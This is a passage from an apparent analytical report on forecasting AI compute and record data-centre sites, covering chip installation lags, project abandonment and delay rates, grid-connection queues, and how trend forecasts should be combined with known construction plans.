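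Suppliers also forecast their sales. In 2026 Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for its next quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. If installation takes another quarter, such a forecast gives about six months' notice of new capacity. Broadcom makes chips for several customers, and the forecaster still has to guess the mix and the prices to convert the revenue into H100e.

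Longer-range plans are less firm. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports a partnership with two investment firms to enable more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. If that is IT power, it could run about 20 million H100e even at the efficiency of Google's existing TPUs, which is as much compute as the world had bought by the end of 2025. But Broadcom had closed only the first $35 billion of financing, for a 1 GW deployment.

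Past sales can also overstate operating compute, because a sold chip may still be in a warehouse, on a lorry or in a half-assembled server. A simple correction is to assume a fixed lag between sale and operation, and count only chips sold at least that long ago. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were operating if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. The correction is large because sales had grown so fast that about a fifth of all capacity ever sold had been sold in the previous few months.

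There is little evidence on the actual lag. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had reduced it to "within weeks" by the end of the year. Installation time is counted from delivery, which can come well after the recorded sale, so the full lag from sale can be longer. The lag can also change for the whole industry at once. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months.

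Using a single lag for all chips gives the wrong operating share, even when that lag equals the average wait. Epoch AI gives the example of a market in which a third of chips start work immediately and the rest wait a year. If the total sold triples every year, as it did in 2025, chips sold more than a year ago make up a third of the total, and all of them are running. A third of the newer chips are also running, so the operating share is 56%. Applying the average wait of eight months to every chip would give 48%, and the more typical wait of a year would give 33%.

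A constant lag between selling chips and installing them shifts the compute growth curve later without changing its slope. A lengthening lag is more likely to mislead a forecaster, because sales can stay strong while uninstalled chips pile up. Epoch AI argues that customers will eventually stop buying chips they can't install. Strong sales are therefore good evidence that there was no severe bottleneck in the recent past, but weaker evidence about the present.

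### Why chips and sites must not be added together

A building without chips computes nothing, and neither does a chip without power. An order for chips and a contract for a building may therefore describe the same future capacity. For one company:

operating capacity = the smaller of (capacity of its installed chips, capacity its powered buildings can hold)

A company's usable compute is limited by its chips or its powered buildings, whichever supports less. If it has received chips worth 500,000 H100e but has powered buildings for only 300,000, it can run 300,000. Adding the chip order to the building plan would wrongly give 800,000. Capacity also can't start until both are ready, so if the chips are ready in March and the power arrives in September, it starts in September.

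Comparing world totals for chips and data-centre capacity gives only an upper limit on usable compute. Suppose a second company has the opposite problem, with chips worth 300,000 H100e and room for 500,000. Together the two companies have chips worth 800,000 H100e and room for all of them, but they can run only 600,000 unless one rents space or chips to the other.

The real figures overlap in the same way. The 5.2 million H100e that Epoch AI found at known sites in March 2026 were already part of the 20.2 million sold. Announcements increase the overlap because several companies can each announce the same capacity. At Abilene, for example, Crusoe is developing the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic, so anyone adding the two companies' fleets together has to count it only once.

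Comparing chip-based estimates with site-based ones is a useful check only if the two are independent, and sometimes they aren't. Epoch AI's count of the chips that xAI owned comes from its analysis of xAI's sites. Until March 2026, it also inferred Amazon's total output of Trainium2, Amazon's own AI chip, from sites Amazon was building for Anthropic. When Epoch AI switched to a figure Amazon had disclosed, the estimate fell from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. The old estimate would have seemed to agree with those sites because it was derived from them.

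### Sites and training clusters

A training cluster is a group of chips connected so they can work on one training run. It can be much smaller than the site that houses it. Colossus 2, for instance, serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Epoch AI also counts neighbouring buildings as one site, whether or not a network connects them.

Developers have often used far fewer chips for a training run than they had. Meta owned more than 700,000 H100e at the end of 2024, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Putting Meta's whole fleet into the formula for FLOP would have overestimated the run's compute by a factor of more than 20, even with the correct utilisation and run length.

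Developers can link campuses into a cluster larger than any single site, but so far they have done this only at well below record scale. In November 2025 Epoch AI calculated that, on current trends, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e. Epoch AI's June 2026 list put QTS Cedar Rapids at 3.5 million H100e in November 2027, enough to host that run alone, but the revised figure of 2.25 million is too low. The site's user could still perform as many operations by training about 11% longer or by using capacity at another campus, so a large cut to the record site's projected capacity need not mean an equal cut to the largest training run.

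## How much of the announced pipeline gets built, and how late

A developer can fall short of an announcement in four ways. It can abandon the project, finish late, build less than it promised, or open one building at a time when forecasters had expected the whole site at once. These affect a forecast differently, and a simple formula keeps them apart:

expected capacity at a date = announced capacity × chance of completion × share of announced size built × share of that open by the date

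Suppose a 1,000 MW campus is listed as opening in December 2027. If the campus has a 67% chance of completion, the developer builds 90% of what it announced, and half of the buildings are open by that date, the expected capacity is about 300 MW. The expected capacity rises to about 600 MW once the other buildings open. A forecaster who attributed the whole shortfall to abandonment would still expect 300 MW in 2030.

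Abandoning a project removes its capacity for good. Fortune (2026) reported that one developer had scrapped a six-building, 250 MW campus, citing changes to zoning rules, after residents protested about water use, air quality and costs. Phased opening is easy to mistake for abandonment. Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, with only 50 MW to open in 2026. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis article by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), says some public lists had all 1.2 GW opening that year. If the first building is late, only 50 MW is delayed, but those lists would show a shortfall of 1,200 MW.

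Delays that look alarming can have little lasting effect. The developer DataOne promised 100 MW in New Jersey by the end of 2025 and had about 25 MW running in mid-December. Its first 50 MW building took 10 or 11 months instead of the planned four, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider very fast. Core Scientific promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025, and satellite images that October showed several buildings without cooling equipment. A year later, Core Scientific was billing CoreWeave for 485 MW of the 590 MW under contract, according to Benzinga's *Core Scientific Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

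Outsiders often can't tell whether a stalled project will be finished late or never, so a forecaster needs some rule for when to stop waiting for it. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico originally had a public start date in late 2026. In June 2026 Oracle was telling investors to expect the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expected 2029 because the site's gas pipeline lacked approval. According to The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* (2026), Oracle issued a force majeure notice that autumn to protect itself financially against delay or cancellation.

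### The Federal Reserve staff model

*Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), a paper by five economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, forecasts data-centre investment from individual projects. It uses records from 2003 to September 2025 from Dodge Construction Network, a company that tracks US building projects from the planning stage onwards. The paper treats a project as abandoned if it is recorded as abandoned or has been in planning for 48 months without starting. About 95% of the projects that ever start do so within four years, so this rule wrongly counts few of them as abandoned.

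Projects that had left the planning stage gave them these averages:

| | All projects | Projects over $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 1,711 | 169 |
| Share abandoned | 33% | 30% |
| Months from plan to start | 11 | 15 |
| Months from start to completion | 9 | 20 |
| Value | $100 million | $700 million |

Construction time depends on the value of the project, *V*, in billions of dollars:

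months of construction = 19.15 + 2.15 × ln *V*

A $1 billion project takes about 19 months to build, and a tenfold increase in value adds five months. The model spreads each project's spending evenly over its construction. Builders usually spend faster at the beginning, but they install the servers towards the end, so the economists consider an even spread a reasonable compromise.

Total investment in month *t* is then:

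*I*(*t*) = sum of *V*ᵢ ÷ *T*ᵢ over all projects *i* for which *s*ᵢ ≤ *t* < *s*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the month construction of project *i* starts and *T*ᵢ is the number of months it takes. A project adds an equal amount every month during construction and nothing before or after.

A made-up portfolio of three projects shows how the model behaves:

| Project | Stage | Value | Months of construction | Spending per month | Chance of being built |
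|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Started six months ago | $1 billion | 19.2 | $52 million | 100% |
| B | Entered planning this month | $200 million | 15.7 | $13 million | 67% |
| C | Entered planning this month | $10 billion | 24.1 | $415 million | 67% |

In twelve months, A will still be under construction. B and C, if they go ahead, will have started a month earlier. Expected spending in that month is 52 + 0.67 × 13 + 0.67 × 415, or $339 million. But actual spending won't be close to that. It will be $52 or $65 million if the developer abandons C, and $467 or $480 million if it doesn't, depending on whether B goes ahead.

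The real forecast has the same two-peaked shape, because a few enormous plans, such as the Stargate project, make up much of the total. Brandsaas and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each time drawing the abandonment rate and construction times from a narrow range around their estimates, then removing plans at random at the drawn rate. Average investment rose from about $60 billion a year at the end of 2024 to $370 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of about $240 billion to $450 billion. The giant projects remain in about two thirds of simulations, so the upper peak is larger and the median is above the mean.

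Abandonment varied from about 20% to 45% from year to year. Raising it from 33% to 45% lowers the share of plans that survive from 67% to 55%, which cuts mean investment by about 18% (55 ÷ 67 = 0.82). In the three-project portfolio, the mean falls by only 15%, because A has already started and isn't at risk. The median can fall much further. If abandonment rises to 55%, the portfolio's mean falls to $245 million, but its median drops from $467 million to $65 million, because C is now more likely than not to be abandoned. A small change of opinion about one project can therefore greatly change a forecast that gives only a median.

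The simulated range is probably too narrow. The economists let the average abandonment rate vary with a standard deviation of only one percentage point, although the yearly rates differ by as much as 25 points. They also simulate each project's outcome independently, so none of the simulations includes a fall in investors' enthusiasm for AI, which would affect many projects at once.

A forecast of compute also needs different timing, because builders spend money throughout construction but capacity arrives only at the end. The forecaster can keep the same abandonment rate and durations but should count each building's capacity from its completion at *s*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ, plus any time needed to install the chips. Beyond about a year, unannounced plans matter more and more, and the Federal Reserve records don't include them.

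### Do the rates hold for gigawatt campuses?

Half of the 1,711 projects behind the 33% were worth about $10 million or less, while plans recorded in 2025 averaged just under $2 billion. A gigawatt campus costs far more than that. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time*, US developers have started construction in 2026 on data centres that will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip. Cleanview, which tracks construction by satellite, counts 38 GW of starts in the past twelve months and at least 25 GW since April, so the cost is between $26 billion and $40 billion per gigawatt.

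Developers abandoned 30% of the 169 larger projects, about the same share as in the whole sample, which offers some reassurance. But with so few projects, the 95% interval is wide, from about 23% to 37%. Nine in ten of these projects were also worth less than $1.1 billion. The construction formula gives 26 months for a $30 billion campus, which is plausible and within Epoch AI's range of 1 to 3.6 years for the first gigawatt, but such a campus is far larger than the projects used to derive the formula.

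Brandsaas and colleagues think their model could err in either direction, because large projects may be more sensitive to the economy but the companies behind them can usually borrow more easily. Campuses with several buildings are a less obvious problem. Dodge often gives such a campus a master record that covers several smaller records. The economists excluded master records when they estimated the abandonment rate, because it was unclear when one should count as abandoned, but included them in the simulations. The simulations assume that a ten-building campus either goes ahead in full or is abandoned entirely, so they can't represent a developer that builds four of the buildings and drops six.

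That exaggerates the two peaks. Suppose project C were ten separate $1 billion buildings, each with an independent 67% chance of being built. The chance that none gets built would be about 1 in 65,000, instead of 1 in 3. Real campuses fall between these two cases. Their buildings share a power supply, a permit and often a single customer, but the developer can still stop half-way.

More recent evidence suggests that larger projects tend to be less advanced. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that 53% of US projects had passed the permitting stage, but they made up only 32% of planned capacity, according to Data Centre & Network News' *US data centre pipeline growth slows in Q1*. The average project still waiting for permits is therefore about 2.4 times as large as the average project that has them. Applying a 33% abandonment rate to capacity assumes that large and small projects fail equally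 often, but most of the planned capacity here is in projects that still need permits and so have more stages left at which they could fail.

Whether a planned data centre gets built may depend less on its size than on who is building it. *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* (Robb, 2026) cites an analyst at Industrial Info Resources who counts more than 70 AI sites above 1 GW announced within a year, many by companies that have never built a data centre. A Bloomberg columnist quoted in The Week says first-time developers account for almost half of the US pipeline. The Uptime Institute estimates that 51% of giant projects will shrink or never be built. This is higher than the Federal Reserve figure, but it includes downsizing, so the two don't necessarily conflict. A figure of 33% is probably too pessimistic for a gigawatt campus that an experienced company has started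 building, and probably too optimistic for a project that a first-time developer has only announced.

### The dispute over 2026

In early 2026, the data company Sightline Climate (2026) estimated that 30–50% of the world's large data-centre capacity due that year was unlikely to open by year-end. It counted 16 GW due across roughly 140 projects, with about 5 GW under construction. The other 11 GW had only been announced, and construction typically takes 12 to 18 months.

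This was an estimate of delay. Latitude Media reported that Sightline had by then counted only nine cancellations among 777 projects announced since January 2024. By the Federal Reserve economists' rule, none of the 777 was old enough to be written off for inactivity, so that count doesn't show how many will eventually be abandoned. The claim changed as it spread. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) said the projects would be late "or may never be built at all". *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims) limited the estimate to the United States and described the capacity as "delayed or canceled". A forecaster using the original estimate would move 5 to 8 GW into 2027, while one using a later version might delete some or all of it.

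Sightline's numbers are slightly odd, because if 30–50% of the 16 GW is late, 8 to 11 GW opens on time, well above the 5 GW it could see under construction. Either it expected some very fast building or it thought its count was missing sites. Its range is similar to what happened in 2025. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that 26% of the 110 projects due that year were late and that developers quietly changed the dates of another 10%. Even so, a record amount of capacity opened in 2025, and a Sightline analyst told Axios (*Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026) that 2026 was on track to beat it.

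In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis rejected the popular claim that much of the US capacity due in 2026 will be late. They trace it to a Bloomberg article that used Sightline's US figures of about 12 GW due in 2026 and 5 GW under construction. They argue that the 5 GW is far too low, because the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than that for themselves. They also argue that nearly all the supposedly late capacity came from early-stage projects that nobody should have expected in 2026. SemiAnalysis expects such projects in 2028 or later. It generally treats a project as past the riskiest stage only once it has two or three of the following: control of the land, a definite source of power, and permits.

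The two companies largely agree about what would happen to those projects, and neither expected all of the unstarted capacity to open in 2026. They disagree partly about whether a project counts as late when it misses a date that was never realistic. Their more substantive disagreement is about how much capacity was under construction, and later evidence favours SemiAnalysis on this. Cleanview's figures imply that US developers started about 19 GW in the year to October 2025, most of which would still have been under construction in February 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Sightline's 5 GW, although the comparison isn't exact because Sightline counted only sites due in 2026.

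SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, and its defence of its own accuracy is weak. It points out that its forecast of what the big cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months, but that does not show the forecast was accurate. It also claims to have correctly predicted that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, but in June that prediction could only be checked against CoreWeave's own guidance. Sightline, which renamed itself Currence that month, had not revised its outlook by July, when *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same 16 GW, 5 GW and 30–50%.

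### What the satellites found

SynMax, another satellite-tracking company, estimated that almost 40% of the US projects due in 2026 were at risk of delay. The Financial Times published the estimate in April, and Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* defines a delay as more than three months behind schedule. One example was a 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Oracle is developing for OpenAI. Ten buildings were due there in the second half of 2026, but in early April SynMax could see only six cleared plots, one of which showed signs of construction. A second OpenAI site, in Milam County, had one building under way.

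OpenAI said its building programme was on schedule, Oracle said that every data centre it was developing for OpenAI was "moving forward on time", and SB Energy, the developer in Milam County, said the same of its site. None gave dates that an outsider could check. These statements may be compatible with the satellite images if "on time" refers to a first building, because SynMax thought one building at Shackelford might open by the end of the year. The whole campus could not plausibly have opened by then, since large projects in the Federal Reserve sample took an average of 20 months to build and these buildings had nine months.

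The length of a delay also depends on which announced date the forecaster starts from. SynMax measures against dates in companies' guidance to investors or in the database of its partner, IIR Energy. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* points out that companies announce opening dates years ahead and later quietly change them, so a project can be two years behind its first date and on schedule for its current one. Delays can also differ between buildings on the same campus. At one site, SynMax expected the first building to be six months late and the second more than seven months early.

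The best evidence on how much the delays matter comes from a test that SynMax ran on its own data. In September 2025, IIR Energy listed 168 projects, with a combined 11 GW, as due by the end of June 2026. According to SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, only 5.5 GW of that opened on time. But about 10 GW opened in total, because another 5.3 GW came from projects that weren't on the list in September. (The two parts add up to slightly more than the total SynMax gives.)

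Half the listed capacity was late, but the list's total was only 10% too high because projects missing from the list added almost as much capacity as the delays removed. A forecaster who knew the true rate of delay and halved the total would have predicted 5.5 GW, a much larger error. Most of the missing projects were probably already under construction in September, given how long data centres take to build. A more complete list would have included them and so needed a larger discount for delays. The two errors may not cancel again, and they are less likely to in a forecast of the record site, where a late campus is replaced only if another of similar size happens to be ready.

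SynMax's test also gives some idea of how late projects run. For 12 projects, the published date was earlier than the earliest date SynMax thought possible. Eleven of them missed the published date, and the average shift was 282 days. For another 39, the published date fell between SynMax's earliest and median estimates. Of these, 31 were late, with an average shift of 106 days. The trend in record sites rises by a factor of 2.5 in 282 days. SynMax chose the test and sells the forecasts, but its comparison with published dates is specific enough for a rival to repeat.

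### The latest counts

Estimates of the capacity due in 2026 differ by a factor of two, even before any discounting. WireByte's *US Datacenter Capacity Delays Raise Concerns* (2026), a fairly weak source, reports figures from the investment bank Jefferies, and Futurism's *Cancel Culture* gives counts for 2027.

| Estimate | Capacity due | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate, early 2026 | 16 GW worldwide in 2026 | 5 GW under construction |
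| Sightline's US figures, as Knuhtsen and colleagues report them | 12 GW in 2026 | 5 GW under construction |
| Jefferies, in WireByte, June 2026 | 24 GW in the US in 2026 | 12 GW under construction |
| SynMax | 22.6 GW in 2026 | At least 4 GW will miss the year |
| Bloomberg's count, in Futurism | 21.5 GW in 2027 | 6.3 GW under construction |

"Half of 2026 capacity" could therefore mean 6 GW or 12 GW. SynMax's shortfall is about 18% of capacity, much lower than the 40% of projects it considered at risk. This is partly because a project can be three months late and still open within the year.

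The outlook for 2027 seems worse. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) compares projects the same length of time before their due dates. Half of those originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024. By June 2026, many of those due in the last quarter of 2027 had not. This comparison is better evidence than the number of unstarted projects, which is always high when due dates are far away.

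Cleanview's November 2026 count, the most recent, lists 58 GW of US data centres under construction and 65 GW in operation. Developers started 8.4 GW in the third quarter, down 28% from a record 11.7 GW in the second, and then 4.6 GW in October alone. Cleanview thinks it is too early to call the dip a trend. The 58 GW is close to the total started in the past two years, about 19 GW in the first year and 38 GW in the second. That suggests data centres take roughly two years on average from first foundations to opening, longer than the 12 to 18 months that Sightline assumed. A forecaster using the shorter figure would expect much of this capacity six months to a year too early.

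Politics could also raise the abandonment rate. After the November elections, nine states with 41% of planned US capacity have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause on data centres. These pauses matter more than earlier moratoriums, which Knuhtsen and colleagues played down because they covered places where almost nobody was building (Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned). If the pauses stopped every planned project in the nine states and the usual third of the rest failed, about 60% of planned capacity would be abandoned. The true figure should be much lower, because developers can move elsewhere, pauses end, and most of the pledges wouldn't affect buildings already under construction.

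### Requests for grid power

A developer usually asks a grid operator or utility for a connection long before construction starts. These requests are the earliest sign of new demand, but they also overstate it the most. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large electricity users in April 2026, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Data centres accounted for over 87% of that total. The record for electricity demand in Texas is about 85 GW.

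SemiAnalysis classes 311 GW of the Texas requests as phantom demand, a 76% discount. This is the firm's own judgment, not ERCOT's, and depends on unpublished site-level data. Nobody will be able to check the figure for years, but the requests clearly need a very large discount.

Queues overstate what will be built partly because developers pursue several sites in parallel to find out which will get permits and power first, as Latitude Media explains. A company that wants one 500 MW data centre may apply in four places, adding 2,000 MW to the queues. Giving each request a 25% chance of being built produces the right expected total, but the wrong uncertainty if the forecaster treats the requests as independent. The calculation would then show a 32% chance that the company builds nothing and a 26% chance that it builds at least two data centres, when it intended to build exactly one. Where possible,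 the forecaster should group requests by company and customer before applying any discount.

Other requests come from developers who have no customer or financing and may never find either. Even serious companies apply for more than they expect to get. The cloud company IREN has 0.1 GW operating, more than 5 GW of secured power and more than 35 GW in development. Its co-chief executive told investors that many of the projects in development are early-stage and "not all of them will convert to grid connection agreements", according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*.

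To discourage speculative applications, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which requires applicants to show that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and agree that the grid operator can cut their power. The fee is trivial for a project costing tens of billions of dollars, so proof of site control is probably the stronger deterrent. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative applications have slowed since the law took effect. If so, a discount based on older requests will be too large for newer ones, because some of the weakest applicants no longer apply.

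A data centre with a genuine request for a grid connection may still open years late. In Britain, 315 data centres were waiting for 73 GW of connections in June 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*. One of the country's best-known projects, the 90 MW Nscale site in Essex, was due to open in 2027, but the local network operator can't supply enough power until the early 2030s. The project may well open at full size several years late, so reducing its capacity by some percentage would be the wrong correction.

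The right discount for abandonment depends on how early a list includes projects. SemiAnalysis estimates it at about 76% for requests in Texas. For announced US projects it is around half, according to Sightline's founders, Zou and Taylor, in *The IPO boom is back, baby!*. It is a third for plans in Dodge's records, and small once construction has begun. Applying one list's discount to another can count the same failures twice. If a forecaster removes another third from the 99 GW of Texas requests that SemiAnalysis considers real, some of that third will be for projects that SemiAnalysis has already removed.

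## When a known project should change the forecast, and how

After discounting the plans, a forecaster has two forecasts for the same date, one from the trend and one from known construction. If they disagree, the right choice may be the trend forecast, the construction forecast, or something in between, depending on the circumstances.

The argument for letting a known project change the forecast has four premises:

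1. Plans contain information that the past series lacks.
2. This information is reliable enough to use once the forecaster has discounted it.
3. The trend does not already reflect it.
4. The forecaster's changes remove more error than they add.

A data centre's planned capacity in H100e is partly an extrapolation, because it depends on the chips that the forecaster expects the owner to buy. In October 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for QTS Cedar Rapids by 39%, although its changelog listed no change in the site's power. Epoch had changed the assumed hardware, replacing 129,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips with 202,000 of the older B300s. The information that a construction site adds to past records is mostly its power and its dates. A forecaster who treats the whole H100e figure as new information is partly correcting one trend with another.

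Projections can be unreliable even for sites that are well under way. The June 2026 list put Google's Cedar Rapids site at 310,000 H100e in May 2027. Six weeks later, Epoch AI's *Google Cedar Rapids* (2026) projected 816,000 for the same quarter. Projected dates also change. The June list had Amazon's New Carlisle site growing to 820,000 H100e on 21 June, ten days after publication, but Epoch AI's changelog puts that step on 19 October. Neither revision affected the record, but a discount for abandonment would not have accounted for either.

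### Usual announcements and broken legs

Whether the trend already reflects the plans is harder to judge. Imagine that every January, companies announce enough construction to multiply the record by 3.3, and that they always finish it by December. The record is now 1 million H100e, so the trend forecast for the end of the year is 3.3 million. This January, the companies announce sites that will take the record to that level. A forecaster who raises the forecast in response makes a mistake, because the trend is that steep only because of earlier announcements like these.

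The forecaster learns something only from the difference between this year's plans and the usual ones:

adjusted forecast = trend forecast × (planned growth ÷ usual planned growth)^*k*

Here *k* measures how fully such differences have shown up in what companies built, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If planned growth is the usual 3.3, the bracket equals 1 and the forecast doesn't change, whatever *k* is. Plans to reach 5 million would justify raising the forecast, and plans to reach only 1.5 million would justify lowering it.

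Using this formula properly requires a record of what past plans looked like a year ahead, and almost no such record exists for AI data centres. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the largest site of 2026, Colossus 2, to have 1.4 million H100e. The trend curve it fitted the following June gives 1.6 million for the end of 2026. The plans were therefore close to the trend on the one earlier occasion a forecaster can check, which is weak evidence that a large gap between them is unusual.

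The psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued in the 1950s that simple formulas usually predict behaviour at least as well as experts do, described a case in which a single fact should override the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the forecaster then learns that the professor has just broken his leg, the 90% no longer holds. The override is justified because broken legs are so rare that the formula's data include few or no cases, anyone can check the fact, and its effect on cinema-going is hardly in doubt.

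A newly announced campus usually shouldn't change the forecast, because similar campuses probably contributed to past growth and the trend already reflects them. Overriding the trend requires rarer evidence, such as evidence that something the trend depends on can't happen in time.

Meehl and others later argued that experts see far too many "broken legs", or exceptions that justify overriding a formula. This is the main reason to doubt that adjustments remove more error than they add, and the record series gives some support to this doubt. The fitted curve never misses a past record by more than 19%, which is less than the error Epoch AI allows for in its own capacity estimates. This comparison favours the curve, though, because it was fitted to those same records. A forecaster who adjusted the curve for every new project would often replace a small error with a larger one. It makes more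 sense to adjust only when the gap between the curve and the plans is too big for errors in the plans to explain. For record sites, errors in capacity and date together come to a factor of about 1.5, so a gap of 1.2 is best left alone, but a gap of 2.6 needs an explanation.

### The plateau in the June 2026 list

That factor of 2.6 is the gap between the two forecasts for July 2027. Epoch AI's June list of future record sites shows where it comes from:

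| Expected date | Site | Planned capacity (million H100e) | Fitted curve | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Jun 2026 | New Carlisle | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66–1.1 |
| 1 Jul 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.68–1.1 |
| 1 Oct 2027 | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.7–5.5 |
| 15 Nov 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.1–6.4 |
| 1 Jan 2028 | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 | 5.2 | 3.6–7.6 |

On this list, Colossus 2 sets the record at about a quarter above the curve, then holds it for 15 months while the curve more than quadruples. Even the lower end of the curve's interval for 1 July 2027 is 2.1 million, nearly twice the planned 1.1 million.

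This looks a lot like a broken leg. For the trend to hold, someone has to be running a site of about 2.9 million H100e by July 2027, and nobody seemed to be building one. Such a long gap between records is also rare. The list implied a wait of 457 days for a new record, while the longest wait in the nine published records since August 2024 was 168 days. The analogy is imperfect because a doctor can confirm a broken leg, but a site may be missing from the list only because the list is incomplete.

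Epoch AI expected a "reversion to trend" in late 2027 or early 2028, once QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta Hyperion were finished, but the known sites would bring the record only just inside the trend's 90% interval, and only for a few weeks. Hyperion's 3.7 million H100e would be 29% below the curve, which is equivalent to running three and a half months late. The list has no later record up to the end of the analysis in April 2028, so the record would then fall below the interval again. By early April the curve reaches 7.2 million H100e, about twice Hyperion's capacity.

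The dates in the list are also less precise than they look. Four sites, including Hyperion, have steps dated 1 January 2028, which suggests that the date means something like "around the end of 2027". According to Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* (2026), the dates for that site come from a company spokesperson, who told local news in July 2025 that the first phase would be complete in late 2026 and the second in late 2027. A QTS shell company had requested 616 MW from the grid, which matches the first phase, but the full plan needs more than twice that.

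Satellite images give some support to the spokesperson's dates. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* shows that on 23 October 2026 the first three buildings were complete on the outside and had all their chillers. Because many cars and trucks were parked outside, the analysts concluded that workers were still commissioning the buildings and counted none as operating. Three of the four second-phase buildings had finished shells and the fourth was nearly 90% roofed, more than a year before they were due. The buildings appear to be on schedule, but the power and the chips remain in doubt.

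### Why averaging gives the wrong answer

When two forecasts of the same quantity disagree, the textbook answer is to average them and give more weight to the more precise one. For quantities that grow by multiplication, the forecaster averages the logarithms:

ln *F* = *w* × ln *T* + (1 − *w*) × ln *P*, with *w* = *v*² ÷ (*u*² + *v*²)

*F* is the combined forecast, *T* the trend forecast and *P* the forecast from plans. The errors of *T* and *P*, measured in logarithms, have spreads *u* and *v*. If *u* and *v* are equal, *w* is one half and *F* is √(*T* × *P*). For July 2027, that is √(2.9 × 1.1), or 1.8 million H100e.

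In June 2026, no known project was building a site of that size for that date. The list had several sites at about 1 million by July 2027, and the next was Goodnight, at 2.0 million in October. Changing the weights doesn't help. The forecast is 1.2 million if the plans' spread is a third of the trend's and 2.6 million if it is three times the trend's, and neither figure matches a known site.

The error bars on the average are worse. The trend's 90% interval for July 2027 corresponds to a spread of about 0.2. If the plans have the same spread, the formula for the combined spread, 1 ÷ √(1/*u*² + 1/*v*²), gives 0.14, so the 90% interval for the average runs from 1.4 to 2.3 million. This interval is narrower than that of either forecast, yet it excludes both forecasts. The formula assumes that each forecast is the true value plus some independent noise, but with spreads of 0.2, noise would produce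 a gap this large between the forecasts less than once in a thousand cases. It is much more likely that either the trend has broken or the list is missing something, and averaging the forecasts obscures the need to find out which.

Two months later, Epoch AI projected 1.8 million H100e for Colossus 2 in early 2027, after adding a third building. A forecaster who had averaged would have predicted the same figure, but mostly by luck, since the average would have been 1.8 million whatever SpaceXAI was doing in Memphis. Averaging still has some merit, because the trend reflects many past cases in which somebody expanded a site or opened one that outsiders hadn't expected, and a forecast based on the list alone ignores those cases.

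There is a better way to keep it. The record is a maximum, so it stays below a given level only if every site does:

chance that the record is below *x* = (chance that site 1 is below *x*) × (chance that site 2 is below *x*) × … × (chance that nothing unlisted exceeds *x*)

This holds if the sites succeed or fail independently. Past experience should inform the last factor, which should be close to 1 for dates a few months ahead and lower for later dates.

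Suppose, for illustration, that each planned site has an independent 60% chance of being finished by 1 January 2028, ignoring unlisted sites for now. On the June list, two sites would have at least 3.5 million H100e, and the chance that at least one of them is ready is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. The October cut reduced QTS Cedar Rapids to 2.25 million, leaving Hyperion as the only site with at least 3.5 million. The chance therefore falls to 60%, even though the largest planned site is the same size as before. If Hyperion's chance were 40%, the median forecast would drop from 3.7 million to 2.25 million.

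Treating these projects as independent is probably too optimistic. Epoch AI now speculates that Meta will own the chips at QTS Cedar Rapids as well as at Hyperion, so one change of plan at Meta could delay both.

### When a list of sites works as a ceiling

For dates within the construction lead time, a list of sites can set an upper limit on the forecast. If the list includes every site that could reach record size by a certain date, and there is no longer time to build another, the record on that date can't exceed the largest site on the list. If the trend is above that limit, the forecaster should discard the trend for that date.

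A ceiling should use the shortest lead time any builder could achieve, because one fast builder is enough to break the record. The benchmark is Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's timeline, workers began clearing land next to an existing building on 28 February 2025. The site had 278,000 H100e running by 19 October, less than eight months later, and 1.1 million by 15 June 2026, after fifteen and a half months. The June list was published less than thirteen months before July 2027. To bring the record back on trend by then, an unstarted site would have had to be built faster than Colossus 2 and finish with more than twice its capacity.

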